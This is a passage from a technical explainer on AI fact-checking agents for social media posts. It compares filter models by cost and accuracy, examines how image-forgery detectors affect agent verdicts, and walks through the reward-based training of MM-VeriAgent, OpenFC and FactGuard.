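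The owner also has to find out what the filter misses. Sending 1,000 randomly chosen rejected posts to the agent each day would cost $130. In the example, only about six of these would be false, so a useful estimate would take weeks. A person would have to review the agent's flags, because the agent would wrongly flag about 99 true posts in each sample.

### Choosing posts worth checking

A filter can select posts that are worth checking instead of posts that resemble known falsehoods. It could skip a holiday greeting, which contains nothing to verify, and keep a dated caption about a public event. It would probably keep the festival post, because the caption makes a specific factual statement.

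*HINTSOFTRUTH* (Van der Meer, Korshunov and colleagues, 2025) compared models for identifying posts worth checking. A post qualifies if it makes a verifiable claim that could be harmful, urgent or topical, and the picture is relevant to the claim. The main collection has 4,724 such posts from fact-checking sources and 7,553 other pairs of text and image, most of which are images with ordinary captions from image collections.

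TinyBERT, a text-only model with 14 million weights, was trained for the task on a separate collection of tweets. Its developers chose a threshold at which it would forward about 30 percent of the posts not worth checking, and it reached 77.5 percent accuracy. Pixtral, a vision-language model with 12.4 billion weights, reached 91.8 percent with a short prompt and no training on the task. TinyBERT needed about a ten-thousandth of Pixtral's computation and a hundredth of its time.

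Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that small models are the more practical choice. That makes sense for an organisation with little computing power, but the answer changes when every post that passes the filter costs 13 cents. Weighting their results by the size of each source gives the following rates:

- **TinyBERT** passes on about 89 percent of the posts worth checking and 29 percent of the others.
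- **Pixtral** passes on about 93 percent of the posts worth checking and 9 percent of the others.

If 5 percent of a million posts a day are worth checking, TinyBERT sends the agent about 324,000 posts and Pixtral sends about 135,000. Using Pixtral instead of TinyBERT therefore saves about $24,500 a day in agent charges. Running Pixtral on a million posts would cost about $240 at the price of Gemma 4 12B, a model of similar size. Pixtral is thus the cheaper filter here, even though it needs far more computation than TinyBERT.

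Both filters may do worse on a real feed, where the posts not worth checking are more varied than captions from image collections. TinyBERT also marked more than half of the machine-written captions from one generator as worth checking, although they only described pictures. As generated text becomes more common, this error would send more harmless posts to the agent.

Measured savings can be smaller than a worked example suggests. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tests ways to fact-check comments in peer reviews of scientific papers. A cascade cost about three quarters as much as using GPT-5.5 for every comment. The paper's own method, in which a language model first breaks the comment into parts, cost about half as much as GPT-5.5 alone and scored higher than the cascade. A cascade saves little when the cheap model is unsure about most items. Before building a cascade, an owner can estimate p by scoring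 a few thousand real posts with the intended filter.

### Trained detectors as tools

An agent can also call a trained model, such as a detector of altered or generated images, in the middle of a check.

In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a detector improves an agent's verdicts. Their agent gathers evidence with a tree search similar to T2Agent's. Two copies of a language model then debate the evidence, one challenging the claim and one supporting it, and a third model gives the verdict. The combined version adds the detector's verdict ("real" or "fake") and its confidence to the search as evidence, which both debaters can cite.

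| Agent | MMFakeBench accuracy | MMFakeBench F1 | DGM4 accuracy | DGM4 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without detector | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| With detector | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Adding the detector lowered accuracy on both collections, even on DGM4, a set of news posts with edited faces and texts, where it might have been expected to help.

In one failure, a post that counted as fake had a caption describing a real event, the Scottish politician Nicola Sturgeon answering questions in parliament. The detector gave a probability of 1.000 that the picture was genuine, a web search confirmed the event, and the agent accepted the post. In another case with a convincing face swap, the agent stopped examining the picture after the detector classified it as real.

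Even with a perfect detector, finding that a picture is genuine would reveal little about whether the post is true. In MMFakeBench, 70 percent of the posts are false, but only 10 percent belong to the class with false images. If no other posts have altered or generated pictures, 90 percent have genuine ones, and 60 ÷ 90, or 67 percent, of those posts are false. A "genuine" result should therefore lower the estimated probability that a post is false only from 70 to 67 percent, which is far too little for an agent to treat it as support for the whole post.

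Sagar and colleagues also tested five detectors on their own, but those scores are not comparable with the agent's. One detector, FatFormer, has an accuracy of 0.79 and an average recall of 0.53 over the two classes. With 70 percent false posts, a detector with that recall could reach an accuracy of at most about 0.72, so the detectors must have been tested on a different mix of posts or labels.

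*MM-VeriAgent* reports a result more favourable to detectors. Removing the image-forensics tools from this trained agent lowered its four-way accuracy on MMFakeBench from 70.4 to 67.2 percent. The agent's developers kept only tools that performed well on similar posts and trained the agent to use them. The two results are compatible if a detector helps only when it suits the material and the agent can interpret the detector's output. A sensible rule for a prompted agent is to treat a finding of alteration as evidence about the picture, but never to let a finding of "genuine" end the check or support the caption.

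### How MM-VeriAgent learns to use tools

The developers of MM-VeriAgent used four steps to train its small backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to choose among tools.

**Choosing the tools.** The developers kept only detectors that had beaten GPT-5-mini in their tests. Search engines and similar aids don't give verdicts, so the developers attached each one to GPT-5-mini and measured the improvement. Google search raised the model's accuracy on untrue text from 0.63 to 0.75. A program that describes images in words raised its accuracy on mismatches between text and image from 0.53 to 0.92. Nine tools remained: four for text, four for images and one for whether the two match.

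Recording tool outputs in advance cut the time for a training attempt from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds. GPT-5-mini, acting as a teacher, checked each training post five times while a program stored every tool's output. During later training, the small model receives the stored output instead of running the tool again. This works because each tool always takes the same input from a post, so the agent chooses only which tool to call. The method would not suit an agent that writes its own search queries, and preparing the store for 10,000 posts takes 50,000 teacher runs.

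**Supervised training.** The small model then learned to reproduce demonstrations by the teacher on 8,000 posts, including the teacher's tool calls.

**Reinforcement learning.** For each of the remaining 2,000 posts, the model makes four attempts, with at most three rounds of tool calls in each. Every attempt receives a reward

R = 0.3V + 2S + 2SE + 0.3F

V is 1 if the model correctly judges the post real or fake, and S is 1 if it also picks the right one of the four classes. F is 1 if the answer has the required format. E compares the evidence the model cites with a reference set, dividing the number of items in both by the number in either. Because S multiplies E, good evidence adds nothing to the score when the class is wrong.

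Suppose one attempt picks the right class and has an evidence score of 2/3. Its reward is 0.3 + 2 + 1.33 + 0.3 = 3.93. Another picks the right class with irrelevant evidence and earns 2.6. Two others correctly answer "fake" but name the wrong type, and earn 0.6 each. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group:

A = (R − mean) ÷ standard deviation

With a mean of 1.93 and a standard deviation of 1.41, the values of A are about 1.41, 0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. Training makes the choices in attempts with positive values more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far the model can change at once. When all four attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that post.

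Supervised training raised the model's four-way accuracy from 26.0 to 59.6 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 70.4 percent. Using the last 2,000 posts for more supervised training instead of reinforcement learning gave only 59.8 percent, so the second gain did not come simply from seeing more examples. Leaving the evidence term out of the reward lowered final accuracy to 66.1 percent.

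The trained model also beat its teacher, which reached 57.1 percent with the same tools. The trained model's lead over GPT-5-mini with MMD-Agent's smaller set of tools is only 5.2 points on 1,000 posts, slightly more than chance could explain. Its main advantage is probably its much smaller size, but the paper doesn't report the cost or time per post after training.

### OpenFC and FactGuard

Two other small models also improved a great deal with this kind of training. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to check text claims by searching the web and opening pages. *FactGuard* trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge videos, with one tool for searching the web and another for looking closely at part of a video. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each row comes from different tests, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

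| Agent | Untrained, with tools | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-VeriAgent, MMFakeBench | 26.0 | 59.6 | 70.4 |
| OpenFC, average of six collections | 50.6 | 57.7 | 70.4 |
| FactGuard, FakeSV videos | 57.6 | 62.0 | 79.3 |

OpenFC's demonstrations came from two larger models. One proposed each step, and from the second step onward GPT-5.1, which was not given the correct verdict, reviewed the proposal before the program carried it out. The developers kept 4,361 runs that reached the right verdict and used more than three tool calls. For reinforcement learning, they used 7,483 claims that the model being trained had got wrong in at least one of three attempts, which avoids spending time on claims it already handles reliably.

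OpenFC's reward, unlike MM-VeriAgent's, also favours efficient searching. A correct verdict earns 1 point, the right format earns 0.05, and efficient tool use earns up to 0.15. The baseline for efficiency is the shortest correct run with more than three calls, and the bonus halves for every two calls beyond that baseline. If the baseline is five calls, a correct run with nine calls gets a quarter of the bonus, for a total of at most 1.09 points. Runs with three calls or fewer get no bonus, so that the reward doesn't encourage stopping before an adequate search.

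After training, OpenFC used 9.07 tool calls per claim, compared with 14.91 for DEFAME with GPT-5.1, though DEFAME's figure includes pages it opens automatically. OpenFC made more searches per claim (6.72, compared with 4.27), so its searches could cost more even though its model is much smaller. At 2.5 cents per search, they would cost about 17 cents per claim.

The reinforcement learning took eight A100 processors four and a half days, or 864 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per hour, this would cost about $1,700, the price of 13,000 checks with DEFAME. The searches may have cost more. The model made about 154,000 attempts, with 300 training steps, 64 claims per step and eight attempts per claim. At seven searches per attempt and 2.5 cents per search, that is over a million searches, costing about $27,000. That expense explains why MM-VeriAgent's developers stored tool outputs, although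 this limited the queries the agent could make.

OpenFC's results also show how far the training carries over. Three of its six test collections came from the same sources as the training claims, and three did not. Averaging the published accuracies for each group gives the following percentages:

| System | Familiar collections | Unfamiliar collections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with tools, untrained | 58.8 | 42.4 |
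| OpenFC | 84.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with its own web search | 73.8 | 56.1 |

Training improved the small model on both familiar and unfamiliar claims, but much more on those similar to its training data. The trained agent, OpenFC, was 10 points more accurate than GPT-5.4 on familiar claims and about as accurate on unfamiliar ones. It looks like the better choice for a narrow and stable task. On unfamiliar claims, its main advantage is similar accuracy from a smaller model.

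FactGuard's tests use the newest 15 percent of each collection, so its gains hold for videos somewhat newer than its training examples. Its reward penalises false alarms and missed fakes separately. The table shows how changing these penalties affected its results on FakeSV.

| Penalty for a false alarm : for a miss | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| 1 : 1 | 82.2 | 80.6 |
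| 2 : 1 | 83.2 | 75.0 |

For every 1,000 fake videos, moving from equal penalties to 2 : 1 avoids about 23 false alarms but misses 56 more fakes. Even if a false alarm does twice as much harm as a missed fake, the change makes the agent slightly worse, because 23 × 2 is less than 56. Each new penalty setting also requires another round of training, whereas the owner of a classifier that outputs a score can test many thresholds on saved results in minutes.

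### What training gives up

Training an agent brings back the need for labelled examples. MM-VeriAgent used 10,000 labelled posts, and OpenFC needed correct verdicts to select demonstrations and reward attempts. If the examples are posts by real people, whoever trains the agent takes on the same data protection duties as a classifier's developer.

A trained agent can still look up a story that broke this morning, which a classifier that judges only the content of a post cannot do. Unlike a prompted agent, however, the trained agent needs more training before it can use a tool for a new type of forgery.

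The backbone is also easier to upgrade in a prompted agent. Its owner can switch to a better general model after a round of tests, whereas the owner of a trained agent has to repeat the training. New models appear every few months, so a small trained agent may lose its lead before it has been useful enough to justify the labelling work.

It therefore makes sense to start with a prompted agent and save its tool calls and verdicts, as far as data protection law allows. If people review a sample of these runs anyway, the ones they find correct can later serve as demonstrations. Training becomes worthwhile once the types of post have been stable for some time and running the large model costs more than retraining whenever those types change.
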